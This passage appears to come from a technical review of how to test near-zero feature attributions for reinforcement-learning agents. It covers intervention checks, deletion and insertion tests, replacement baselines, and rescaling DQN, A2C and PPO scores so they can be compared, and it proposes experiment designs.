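Finally, if the explainer responds to the network, replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the scores. The standard version of this test can mislead when attributions are near zero, because a randomly initialised policy often makes all actions almost equally likely and so gets near-zero scores too. To avoid this, the random network's logits can be scaled up until its log-odds vary as much as those of an agent with substantial scores. If the explainer still returns near-zero scores for the log-odds, its settings or background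 data are at fault. If the scores become substantial, the explainer can detect a dependence of that size on these inputs, so the trained agent's near-zero scores deserve more trust.

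## Checking attributions by changing what the agent sees

A near-zero score can be stable across the explainer's settings and still be wrong. A more direct check is to change the feature and record what the agent does, without using the explainer. If a moon lander's tilt has a near-zero score for firing the main engine, the check is to alter the tilt and see whether the probability of firing changes.

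*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to define faithfulness. Attributions are faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs like those the interventions produce. By this definition, anyone who calls a near-zero score faithful must say which interventions they tried and how small an effect they count as zero.

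### Changing one feature

Let $s$ be a recorded state and $s'$ the same state with one feature changed. Three measurements show what the change does to action $a$:

- **Probability:** $\pi(a \mid s') - \pi(a \mid s)$.
- **Log-odds:** the change in $\log\frac{\pi(a \mid \cdot)}{\pi(b \mid \cdot)}$ for each other action $b$.
- **Return:** the return collected after $s'$ minus the return collected after $s$.

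The first two take one extra evaluation of the network. The third requires a simulator that can save a state and restart from it.

The log-odds give the stricter test of the policy. If none of them changes by more than $\delta$, the odds of $a$ against all the other actions together change by a factor of at most $e^{\delta}$, and the probability of $a$ changes by at most $\delta/4$. A limit of 0.05 on the log-odds therefore keeps the change in probability below 0.0125. But when an action is very likely or very unlikely, its probability can change by less than 0.0125 while its log-odds change by much more than 0.05.

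The new values should be realistic, so they should come from recorded states where the other features are similar. If a lander near the ground has always been within 10 degrees of upright, a tilt of 90 degrees tests the policy in a situation that training never covered. It is better to try several values, because a policy may respond only once a feature passes a threshold.

This test finds effects that cancel out in a Shapley value. In the earlier example of two features that both score zero when they are on, switching either one off raises the action's probability by 0.25. However, like perturbation saliency, the test misses redundant features, so the tester should also group features that carry the same information and change them together.

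An edit can also disturb the agent in ways unrelated to the feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) controls for this in a language model. Its edits pass the model's internal state through an encoder and decoder, which reconstruct it imperfectly, so the comparison run also passes the state through both, but without an edit. For an Atari agent, the equivalent control is to redraw the screen without changing anything.

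### Running the episode on

An experimenter can change a feature partway through an episode either in the agent's observation alone, as a faulty sensor would, or in the world itself. Changing only the observation is the cleaner test of a near-zero attribution, because any systematic difference in return must then come from the agent's actions. However, the false reading may conflict with the agent's other observations. If the world itself changes, a fall in return does not show that the agent responded, since a lander that really is tilted may crash whatever its engine does.

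Random events can easily hide a small effect on the return. *TRACER* (2026) reduces this noise when testing a language-model agent that decides how much of each tool's output to keep. It restarts the agent from the same saved snapshot with the chosen settings and again with a single tool's output kept in full, using the same three random seeds for both versions. The paper's attribution model predicted the direction of the measured effect in 84% of cases.

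Shared seeds can reduce the number of runs needed to measure a difference in returns. If returns have a standard deviation of 100, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 141. If shared seeds give the two runs a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 45, and the same precision takes a tenth as many runs. The benefit shrinks once the two episodes diverge and the same random numbers no longer affect the same events.

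When only the observation changes, the three measurements can be read together:

| Probability | Log-odds | Return | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No measurable effect of the feature in these states |
| Almost unchanged | Changed | Unchanged | The policy responds, but the action stays very likely or very unlikely |
| Almost unchanged | Changed or unchanged | Changed | Small differences add up, or the feature affects other actions or later steps |
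| Changed | Changed | Unchanged | The available actions are about equally good |

### Deletion and insertion tests

Testing every feature by hand is slow when there are many, so researchers often test a whole ranking at once. An insertion test starts with a replacement value for every feature and restores the true values one at a time, beginning with the feature that the attribution method ranks highest. A deletion test starts with the true input and replaces features in the same order. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked of $n$ features, and let $q(C)$ be the output when only the features in $C$ keep their true values. The areas under the two curves are

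$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} q(T_k), \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} q(F \setminus T_k)$$

If the ranking is good, the output rises early during insertion and falls early during deletion, so the insertion area is high and the deletion area is low.

For the self-driving car that uses only the direction on the sign and has to guess without it, ranking the direction first gives an insertion area of $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$ and a deletion area of $(0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5$. Ranking the distance first gives 0.75 for both areas.

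Papers define deletion differently. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines it as removing the least important features first and measuring how much the output changes. With this definition, the areas under the deletion and insertion curves add up to 1 if both tests use the same replacement values, but the tests usually use zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Other papers remove the most important features first and report how much the output drops, so a high deletion score is good.

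Both tests depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes neither area, and if a policy ignores its features, every ranking gets the same result. So a good area isn't evidence that near-zero scores are the right size. It is more useful to measure how far the output moves anywhere along the curves. If it moves a long way while every score is negligible, the scores leave out some of the features' effect on the output.

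### Why the replacement values matter

The agent responds to a replacement value as it would to any other observation. In Cart Pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright. Replacing the angle with zero therefore shows the agent an upright pole rather than hiding the angle.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores for deep networks vary widely with the replacement used. It proposes that a good replacement should remove as much information as possible while keeping the input close to the network's training data. These aims conflict, because the replacements that removed information most effectively also made images unrealistic fastest. Insertion has a different bias, because it starts from an unrealistic image and so favours attribution methods that restore something recognisable in a few steps.

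The same problem appears in reinforcement learning. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game. They started with every pixel on the screen replaced, restored 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen), and recorded the agent's output for its original action. They ran each test twice, once with black replacement pixels and once with random ones.

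One method, Occlusion Sensitivity, covers a patch of the screen with a single colour and measures the change in the Q-value. These are its insertion areas for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, beside those of randomly generated maps:

| Map | Insertion from black pixels | Insertion from random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | Close to the random maps | 2.98 |
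| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same method can score very well or worse than chance, depending on whether the replacement used in the test suits the one used by the explainer. The high scores are also suspicious. Huber and colleagues divided each output by the Q-value of the real screen, so the curve ends at 1. An area of 3.08 means that partly black screens received, on average, higher relative values than the real one, so the black patches evidently did more than remove information.

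The results also depended on the choice of output. Q-values combine how good a state is with how good an action is, so the researchers also tested the advantage. With random pixels, randomly generated maps scored slightly higher than all five methods on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, although the differences were far smaller than the variation between states. Even these results may overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers had tuned the methods' settings on the insertion test.

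Another check replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer became random, so the method cannot reliably show why the agent chose one action. It adds up changes across all the actions. Measuring the change for the chosen action alone made the maps depend much more on the trained weights.

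### Testing claims about Atari agents

Early studies of game-playing agents seldom made such checks. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

They then tested three claims on A2C agents that played Breakout and Amidar, a maze game with enemies. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers change the game state and then draws the matching screen, rather than editing pixels. They produced maps with three methods, based on gradients, blurring and removing whole objects.

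The first claim, based on maps that highlight the tunnel, was that the Breakout agent learns to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. The highlighting grew weaker when the bricks shifted left and stronger when they shifted right, so it depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

The second claim concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which saliency maps highlighted about as strongly as the player. The researchers reset the display to zero at intervals, set it to random numbers, held it constant, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran 50 samples of 1,000 steps each. Every manipulation changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score changed little from its normal pattern over time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged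 from 0.04 to 0.27 across the manipulations. The size of an attribution was therefore a poor predictor of how much the agent's behaviour would change.

In the third test, enemies near the player seemed to receive more attention, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency (correlations between −0.06 and 0.04). The test recorded only saliency, so it does not show that the agent's actions ignored how close the enemies were. To show that, the researchers would have had to record the action probabilities as they moved the enemies.

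Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. Likewise, a near-zero score suggests that the agent does not respond to a feature but does not confirm it.

### Scores for one specific action

A feature may change an agent's output a great deal without favouring the action in question. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced SARFA to separate the two. The method removes a feature, turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, and measures the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the chosen action. It also computes $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the relative preferences among the other actions change. The score combines the two:

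$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A white queen that raises the value of every move in a chess position by the same amount gets a score of zero, because $\Delta p$ is zero. A pawn that mainly affects the choice between other moves gets a low score because $K$ is small.

The formula has three drawbacks for investigating a near-zero attribution. First, $S$ is about $2\Delta p$ when $\Delta p$ is small, so a very likely or very unlikely action still gets negligible scores. Second, a large $D$ lowers the score even when the effect is real. With $\Delta p = 0.4$, the score is 0.57 if $D = 0$ but only 0.16 if $D = 9$. Third, if removing the feature makes the action *more* likely, $\Delta p$ is negative and the denominator can reach zero. A low SARFA score therefore does not show that the action's probability stayed the same.

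Applying a softmax to a DQN agent's Q-values also makes the scores depend on the reward scale, even though rescaling the Q-values doesn't change the agent's choices. For a policy-gradient agent, using the actor's logits avoids this conversion.

Puri and colleagues asked 40 chess players to solve 15 puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps and 41% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA also did better at picking out the pieces that three experts considered important. Both results show that SARFA's maps match good human chess reasoning, but not that they match the program's. SARFA only removes pieces, one at a time, so its maps cannot mark an empty square as important and they miss pieces that can stand in for each other.

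### Reconstructing actions and comparing explainers

If attributions describe how an agent decides, we should be able to predict its actions from them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* by counting each feature as a vote for the action to which it contributes most. Votes from features near the player have more weight, and the predicted action is the one with the highest weighted total. Agreement is the share of states in which the prediction matches the agent's action.

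In a simple Pac-Man with four moves, where the agent received object positions instead of an image, hiding one feature at a time reached 68% agreement and SARFA reached 65%. Three gradient methods reached 27% to 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On image-based Atari games, no method exceeded 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods did poorly because they averaged over meaningless inputs, such as an all-zero board.

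However, voting ignores the size of the scores. A feature that scores 0.0001 for going west and 0 for the other moves counts as much as one that scores 0.5. Agreement can therefore be high even when every attribution is near zero. The authors' check on distance is better evidence of actual effects. They altered all the features at a given distance from the player across 6,000 states. Altering distant features rarely changed the chosen action, although some methods had given distant food high scores.

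*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods on four games with numerical inputs. The agent for a basketball game with 520 features was an actor-critic, and the other three agents were DQNs. The benchmark replaces important or unimportant features with zeros and counts how many decisions stay the same. It also adds small random noise to those features and measures how much the output changes.

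The best method depended on which of the two kinds of test was used. In Cart Pole, TabularSHAP came first when the benchmark used zeros and second to last when it added noise to important features. TabularSHAP computes SHAP values for a decision-tree model that imitates the agent, so a near-zero score might also mean that the model failed to reproduce the agent's dependence on that feature.

Counting changed actions reveals little when an agent mostly repeats one action, because most of its decisions stay the same after almost any edit. The Flappy Bird agent, for example, did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped. For six of the seven methods, replacing the supposedly important features left more decisions unchanged than replacing the unimportant ones. TabularSHAP was the exception, with 33% of decisions unchanged after replacing the important features and 57% after replacing the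 unimportant ones.

Later work made saliency analysis more systematic but did not settle how to validate it. Saulières lists 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement learning and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how agents' attention patterns develop, whereas earlier studies mostly inspected individual maps. Møller and colleagues train an explainer for image classifiers to maximise the insertion area directly. Such an explainer needs an independent test because it was trained to score well on this measure.

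### Small effects on actions, large effects on returns

In their second experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether features that matter for an agent's actions also matter for its return. They used the lunar lander and five simulated robots from their study of background data. They measured a feature's importance as its mean absolute SHAP value over 1,000 states, divided by the standard deviation of the action and averaged over all parts of the action, such as the torques on different joints. Then, for each feature, they ran 100 episodes with the agent's reading of that feature fixed at its average value.

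If importance predicts the loss of return, the more important features should leave lower returns when hidden, which gives a negative correlation:

| Task | Correlation between importance and remaining return |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | −0.83 |
| Walker | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

In most tasks, SHAP importance was a useful guide to the effect of hiding a feature, but individual features were often exceptions. In the worst cases, hiding a feature of low importance made the robot fall over or reach a state that ended the episode.

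Hopper, a one-legged robot, was the extreme case. With all its features it earned about 3,660, and hiding any one of them caused a similar collapse. The researchers then trained new agents, each with one feature missing. Most of these earned about 3,000 or more, so most of the features were not individually necessary to do the task fairly well, but the original agent relied on all of them.

A tiny effect on each action can ruin an episode. Suppose a robot falls if it makes one wrong move in 1,000 steps. It always moves correctly when it sees a certain feature, and moves correctly with probability 0.999 when it doesn't. Removing the feature lowers the probability of each correct move by only 0.001, but it lowers the chance of finishing the episode from 100% to $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A score of 0.001 is therefore accurate for a single action but greatly understates the feature's effect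 on the outcome.

Average returns can hide this kind of dependence too. When the Swimmer agent could not read the angle of its front segment, it did very well in some episodes and came to a standstill in others. The rear joint has to move to the opposite side from the front, and without the angle the agent sometimes moved it to the wrong side. Hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown even when hiding each one alone had little effect, so testing features one at a time does not show whether the agent can do without all of them at once.

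### Attributions from re-executed episodes

Engelhardt and colleagues did not use the return itself as the payoff because of the computation required, and left that to future work. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) do something similar for a robot-control model that works from two cameras, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. They divide a successful run into three to six phases and treat each input in each phase as one player in a Shapley calculation. The payoff is the probability that the robot completes its task when some of these inputs are replaced.

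The robot restarts from the same position for every combination. If a replaced camera image makes it miss an object, later images show the consequences, and it may recover. Five phases give 20 players, so the study's 128 random orders require 2,688 runs per task for each type of replacement.

The study compared the resulting rankings with a simpler one based on how much each replacement changes the robot's immediate action. It replaced the top-ranked inputs, or kept only those, and measured task success over 30 simulated tasks. Higher is better in both columns:

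| Ranking | Success lost by replacing top inputs | Success regained by keeping only top inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-executed episodes | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one input at a time, with re-execution | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Re-execution clearly beat immediate sensitivity in both tests. Part of the advantage is built in, because both the tests and the re-executed scores measure task success. The immediate ranking was still far better than chance, which agrees with the robot results of Engelhardt and colleagues that the sensitivity of actions gives some information about outcomes but is not enough on its own.

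Recovery explains some of the gap. Among pairs of inputs that could partly substitute for each other, the later input raised the success rate by 0.025 when the earlier one was intact and by 0.082 when it was not. An input with a near-zero effect in a normal run may therefore be a backup that matters only after something else fails.

Kim and Park studied a single model in simulation, which learned from demonstrations rather than by policy gradients. Their results support testing outcomes separately from actions, but do not show how often the two tests give different results for A2C or PPO agents.

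### The objection that altered inputs are unrealistic

All these tests face the objection that a network's response to an impossible input reveals little about its normal behaviour. Atrey and colleagues raise it against pixel edits, which produce screens the game could never draw. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that when performance falls after a deletion, the cause may be either the missing information or the strangeness of the input.

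One alternative to deleting features is to replace them with realistic values. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* does this for images by generating a matching image of another class and copying parts of it into the original. For games, ToyBox changes the underlying state and redraws the screen. But a realistically drawn screen can still show something that never occurs in normal play, such as an Amidar score that starts at 3,000 and falls at every step. Altering the game can also change more than intended, since moving the player changes its distance from every enemy.

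Training a model on altered inputs can make them familiar to it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) trained language classifiers on inputs with some features removed and found that such inputs were then much less out-of-distribution for them, whichever replacement it used for the removed features. This approach suits an agent that has not been trained yet, but it is less helpful for an existing one, because retraining produces a different agent, which may use its features differently.

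A response that takes less work is to repeat the test with several replacements. Kim and Park used average inputs, plain grey, blurring and noise. The rankings from different replacements correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, and the top three inputs overlapped by 86% to 93%. The sizes of the scores varied more, so Kim and Park rely on the rankings. This is only partly reassuring for near-zero attributions, because there the question is how large the scores are.

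The objection is weaker when the test finds no effect than when it finds a large one. Strange inputs often disrupt a network, so if an action's log-odds stay the same under both realistic and strange values, the action is probably independent of the feature in that state. However, a replacement can also leave the log-odds unchanged by pushing the network into a region where its output is flat, such as a tanh at its limit. Realistic values therefore have to come first, with strange ones used only as added support.

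### When "no effect" is a fair description

A near-zero score by itself supports only the statement that the explainer assigned little credit to the feature. The following conditions, which combine the experiments above with the earlier derivations, would justify the stronger statement that *this feature does not affect this action here*:

1. **The action's log-odds stay within a limit.** The tester chooses the limit in advance and checks the action against every alternative, along with its probability. For a continuous action, the limit applies to the network's output before any cut-off.
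2. **The new values cover the feature's realistic range.** They include values on both sides of any threshold that matters in the task, and the result holds for more than one way of choosing them.
3. **Related features get a joint test.** If changing a group of features together has an effect that changing each alone does not, the features are redundant, and the claim fails for the group.
4. **The states match the claim.** "Here" may mean one state or a described set of states. A claim about a whole task needs states in which the action is likely and rare situations in which the feature might matter.
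5. **The test can detect an effect.** Changing a feature that the agent is known to use, or adding a small known dependence to the logits, should produce the expected change. An unedited control should produce none.

The number of states tested limits how general the claim can be. If 300 independently chosen states show no change above the limit, we can be 95% confident that such changes occur in fewer than 1% of similar states. Three hundred consecutive frames from one episode give much weaker evidence because they are nearly identical.

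None of these conditions covers the return. To say that the agent does not *need* the feature, the tester has to hide it for whole episodes and show that the return falls by less than a stated amount. Beechey and colleagues separate this question about outcomes from questions about behaviour. A careful report of a near-zero score for tilt might therefore read: "In 300 independently sampled states below 10 metres, changing the observed tilt by up to 10 degrees changed the log-odds of firing the main engine relative to any other action by less than 0.05. We did not test the effect on landing."

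## Comparing explanations of agents trained by different algorithms

People often notice near-zero attributions when they plot the scores of a DQN, an A2C and a PPO agent side by side and one agent's bars are hardly visible. The bars often measure different things because these algorithms produce outputs in different units, so it is worth checking for this before asking why that agent ignores its features.

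### Why raw sizes are not comparable

A DQN agent's Q-values are in units of reward, so their attributions can be of any size. Qian and Zhao list scores for their Ms. Pac-Man DQN agent in several states, and in one state the 16 scores add up to about 642, whereas scores for an action's probability can't add up to more than 1. This total is suspicious even for a Q-value, because with clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, correct Q-values lie between −100 and 100, so no two can differ by more than 200. Either the network badly overestimated its returns or the scores combine several outputs.

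Q-values also contain a part that has no bearing on the choice of action. Since $Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$, linearity splits each score in two:

$$\phi_i(Q_a) = \phi_i(V) + \phi_i(A_a)$$

The first term is the same for every action. A lander that is falling fast has a lower expected return whatever it does next, so vertical velocity could have a large score for all four Q-values without affecting which one is largest. An actor's softmax cancels any term shared by all actions.

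Continuous actions have physical units. A score of 0.5 is an eighth of the range for a motor that accepts torques from −2 to 2, but negligible for one that accepts torques from −100 to 100.

### Putting the outputs on a common scale

The following procedure makes the scores more comparable:

1. Explain every agent on the same states, with the same background data. A fair pool takes equal numbers of states from each agent's recordings. Otherwise, an agent that drifts sideways may get larger scores for horizontal position simply because its position varies more.
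2. Subtract the mean over all actions from each Q-value or logit. For Q-values this removes the state value, and for an actor it gives the centred logits. Continuous actions skip this step.
3. Divide the scores by the standard deviation of the resulting output over the shared states. Engelhardt and colleagues scaled their robots' scores in a similar way.
4. Mark constant outputs as undefined. Their scores and their standard deviation are both zero, and 0/0 has no value.
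5. Compare rankings across seeds before comparing sizes.

For $K$ discrete actions with outputs $f_a$, the second and third steps give

$$\hat\phi_i(a,s) = \frac{\phi_i(\tilde f_a, s)}{\text{SD}(\tilde f_a)}, \qquad \tilde f_a(s) = f_a(s) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_b f_b(s)$$

This can work because, under the temperature formula for entropy-regularised policies, an actor's centred logits equal the centred Q-values divided by the temperature. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the temperature, along with any reward multiplier.

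Suppose two independent features, $x$ and $y$, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both are 1 in the explained state. A DQN agent's Q-values are $40 + 11x + 4y$ for going right and $43 + 10x$ for going left. An A2C agent has learned the same preferences at a temperature of 20, so its log-odds for right against left are $(-3 + x + 4y)/20$. These are the attributions for going right:

| Explained output | DQN: $x$ | DQN: $y$ | A2C: $x$ | A2C: $y$ |
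|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value or probability | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Centred Q-value or centred logit | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| The same, divided by its standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

By the raw scores, $x$ matters nearly 900 times as much to the DQN agent as to the A2C agent, and a different feature matters more to each agent. After rescaling, the two agents' scores are identical.

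Dividing the scores by the output's standard deviation hides how much the output varies. An actor whose log-odds vary by 0.001 can have the same scaled scores as one whose log-odds vary by 10. Analysts therefore have to report the standard deviation beside the scaled scores, and they should decide in advance how small it can be before they treat the output as constant.

Some comparisons of attributions are invalid whatever scale is used. Each Atari agent learns its own 16 features from the screen, so feature numbers don't correspond across agents. Qian and Zhao report that feature 12 contributed most for PPO and feature 11 for A2C, but those numbers can't be used to compare the two agents. Even two PPO agents trained from different seeds would have different features under the same number. A comparison of such agents has to use something they share, such as regions of the screen.

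Seeds matter because agents can behave identically while using different features. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) used a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events, to confirm that several policies behaved identically in their environment. Saliency methods still gave the policies different attributions, and their behaviour diverged when conditions changed. If the most important feature varies among five PPO agents, a difference between one PPO agent and one DQN agent is no evidence of a difference between the algorithms.

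### Three agents that land a spacecraft

Qian and colleagues compared the three algorithms on LunarLander, whose features have the same meaning for every agent. The eight features are the lander's horizontal position, altitude, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, angle and angular velocity, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. Vertical velocity had the largest attributions for all three algorithms, followed by altitude for DQN and PPO and by horizontal position for A2C.

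Vertical velocity ranks first for each agent regardless of the scores' units, because multiplying all of an agent's scores by a constant doesn't change their order. But each agent had its own recordings, and the scores may also explain different outputs. If the DQN scores explain Q-values, vertical velocity may rank first only because it predicts the return. Centring the Q-values would show whether this is the reason.

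The linear copies of the agents seem to contradict the ranking. Each copy predicts the number of the action, where 0 is doing nothing, 1 and 3 are firing the side engines, and 2 is firing the main engine. The coefficient of vertical velocity is −2.69 in the PPO copy and −3.29 in the A2C copy, but only −0.03 in the DQN copy.

The DQN agent may still use vertical velocity even though the coefficient here is tiny. Suppose an agent fires the left and right engines equally often when falling slowly, and the main engine when falling fast. The average action number is 2 in both cases, so a linear model could give vertical velocity a coefficient of zero even though velocity determines which engine fires. The DQN copy also imitated the original agent very poorly, with a return of −1,471% of the original's.

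Large coefficients can also be misleading, because a feature with a large coefficient may contribute little in a given state. In the PPO copy, angular velocity has a coefficient of 4.57 and vertical velocity has one of 2.69. But in the state that Qian and colleagues work through, vertical velocity contributes 0.46 to the prediction and angular velocity only 0.06, because the lander is barely rotating. The size of a coefficient also depends on the feature's units, since it measures the change in the prediction per unit of the feature.

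The agents differ in skill, which makes the second-place result hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues describe the A2C and DQN agents as weaker than the PPO agent. A logistic regression copy of the DQN agent chose the same action as the original in 73% of states and earned about twice its return, which suggests that the original was far from optimal. Horizontal position may rank second for A2C because of the algorithm, because that agent had not finished learning, or because it strayed further from the landing pad. One agent per algorithm is too few to separate these explanations.

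### Decision rules for Cart Pole and MountainCar

Cart Pole allows a comparison between two methods as well as three algorithms. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, introduced SILVER, which converts an agent's Shapley values into a linear rule for choosing between two actions. ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, fits its linear rule to all the recorded states and actions instead. For PPO, the two published rules are based on

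$$f_{\text{SILVER}} = -0.193x - 0.523\dot x - \theta - \dot\theta + 0.0014$$

$$f_{\text{ReShap}} = 0.508 + 0.892x + 5.57\dot x + 38.7\theta + 5.94\dot\theta$$

where $x$ and $\dot x$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The opposite signs are only a convention. A positive $f$ means pushing left in SILVER, while ReShap's $f$ predicts the action number, which is higher for pushing right.

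The sizes of the coefficients are partly arbitrary as well. If a rule pushes left whenever $f$ is positive, doubling every coefficient and the constant changes no decisions. Dividing each rule by its coefficient for angular velocity removes this freedom:

| Agent | SILVER: position | SILVER: cart velocity | SILVER: angle | ReShap: position | ReShap: cart velocity | ReShap: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
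| DQN | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| PPO | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 6.52 |
| A2C | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.50 |

All six rules favour pushing the cart in the direction the pole is leaning or falling, which is how to balance it. Otherwise, no algorithm shows a consistent pattern of weights across SILVER and ReShap. SILVER gives the PPO agent the smallest weight on the angle, while ReShap gives it by far the largest. A2C's weight on position matches DQN's in SILVER but is close to PPO's in ReShap.

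SILVER's three rules all earned the maximum score of 500 in tests, so poor play can't explain the differences among them. Evidently, several different rules can balance the pole equally well. The two methods' rules could differ because the methods fit them differently or because each paper trained its own agents.

SILVER's rules for MountainCar show how missing units can make a rule impossible to interpret. In this task, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The rule for A2C is to accelerate left if $0.003x - \dot x - 0.12$ is positive and right otherwise. In the environment's usual units, the position $x$ never exceeds 0.6 and the velocity $\dot x$ lies between −0.07 and 0.07, so this expression is always negative. The expression in the PPO rule, $0.35x - \dot x - 0.3$, is also always negative. Under either rule, the car would therefore accelerate right in every state,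 even though both rules have non-zero coefficients.

A car that only accelerates right never gets out of the valley. But Li, Siddique and Cao report that both rules outperformed the agents they came from, so the formulas probably use standardised features. The formulas don't include units, so they alone don't show whether the rules respond to the car's state at all.

### An experiment to separate the causes

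No published study appears to vary the algorithm, the reward scale and the explainer together. The design proposed below would do so on LunarLander, where the features have fixed meanings and only 256 subsets to evaluate.

Train DQN, A2C and PPO with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using five seeds for each combination. This gives 45 agents. Keep the network size, the number of training steps and the entropy coefficient fixed, and either turn advantage normalisation on for both A2C and PPO or turn it off for both. Then explain the centred Q-values or centred logits of every agent, on the same states, with three explainers:

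- KernelSHAP, with the agent's own recordings as background data
- KernelSHAP, with background data pooled from all the agents
- Integrated gradients, averaged over baselines from the same pool

This gives 135 sets of attributions. The first two explainers differ only in their background data, and the last two differ only in their method. Scores for the action probabilities need no further training and can separately show what the softmax hides.

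"Near-zero" needs a definition that suits both kinds of agent. For A2C and PPO, it could mean that no feature's score for any log-odds exceeds 0.05. A DQN agent has no log-odds, so its scores can explain the difference between two Q-values instead. These could count as near-zero when they are below 1% of the usual gap between the Q-values of its two best actions. Dividing by this gap also removes the effect of the reward multiplier.

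The causes predict different patterns:

| Where the near-zero scores appear | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| One algorithm, at every multiplier, with every explainer | The algorithm, with these settings |
| One multiplier, in all three algorithms, with every explainer | The reward scale |
| All algorithms and multipliers, but only with the agents' own recordings as background | Background data that vary too little |
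| All algorithms and multipliers, but only with one attribution method | The attribution method |
| One algorithm, at one multiplier, with every explainer | An interaction between algorithm and reward scale, such as large rewards destabilising A2C but not PPO |
| One algorithm, and only with its own recordings | An interaction between algorithm and explainer, such as an agent that repeats one action and so records few situations |
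| One multiplier, and only with the agents' own recordings | An interaction between reward scale and explainer, such as agents that crash early and record only short episodes |
| One algorithm, at one multiplier, with one explainer | An interaction between all three |
| A few seeds, scattered across algorithms and multipliers | Chance in training |
| The same features in every agent, with high returns | A task that does not require those features |

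The rank correlation for each pair of agents measures how similar their rankings are. At each multiplier, an algorithm's five seeds give 10 pairs, and two algorithms give 25 pairs with one agent from each. If the correlations are about as high between algorithms as within them, the choice of algorithm has little effect on the ranking. The pairs are not independent, but a permutation test accounts for this by reassigning the ten agents to two groups of five in all 126 possible ways. If the real grouping separates the rankings better than any other, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

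Five seeds are enough to detect consistent differences but not to estimate how often a policy collapses. If a fifth of all runs collapse, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five will. When none of the five collapses, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Any combination that produces one collapsed agent is worth running with more seeds.

The design must also control for differences in skill. Saving each agent at regular intervals during training lets researchers compare a finished A2C agent with an earlier version of a PPO agent that earned the same return. If their rankings agree but the finished PPO agent's ranking differs, skill explains the difference better than the algorithm does. Matching returns is an imperfect control, since two agents can earn the same score while failing in different ways.

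### A cheaper order of tests for one agent

Someone with a single trained A2C or PPO agent doesn't need 45 more. The order below, also a proposal, leaves retraining until last:

1. Measure the range of the log-odds for every pair of actions, over every input that the explainer evaluates. If the range is wide, go to step 2. If it is narrow, go to step 3.
2. Recompute the scores for the log-odds, with no limit on the number of features. If they become substantial, the original output or the feature selection was at fault. If not, test individual features by changing them directly.
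3. Repeat the measurement on states from another agent or from random play. If the range becomes wide, the original recordings covered too few situations.
4. If the range stays narrow, measure it for versions of the agent saved during training. A range that was once wide and then shrank points to a policy that collapsed. A range that was never wide points to an agent that never learned to use its features.
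5. Retrain with three new seeds and the same settings. If the new agents respond to their features, the original run was unlucky.
6. If they don't, retrain with the same three seeds at reward multipliers of 0.1 and 10.
7. Try another algorithm only if none of these changes helps.

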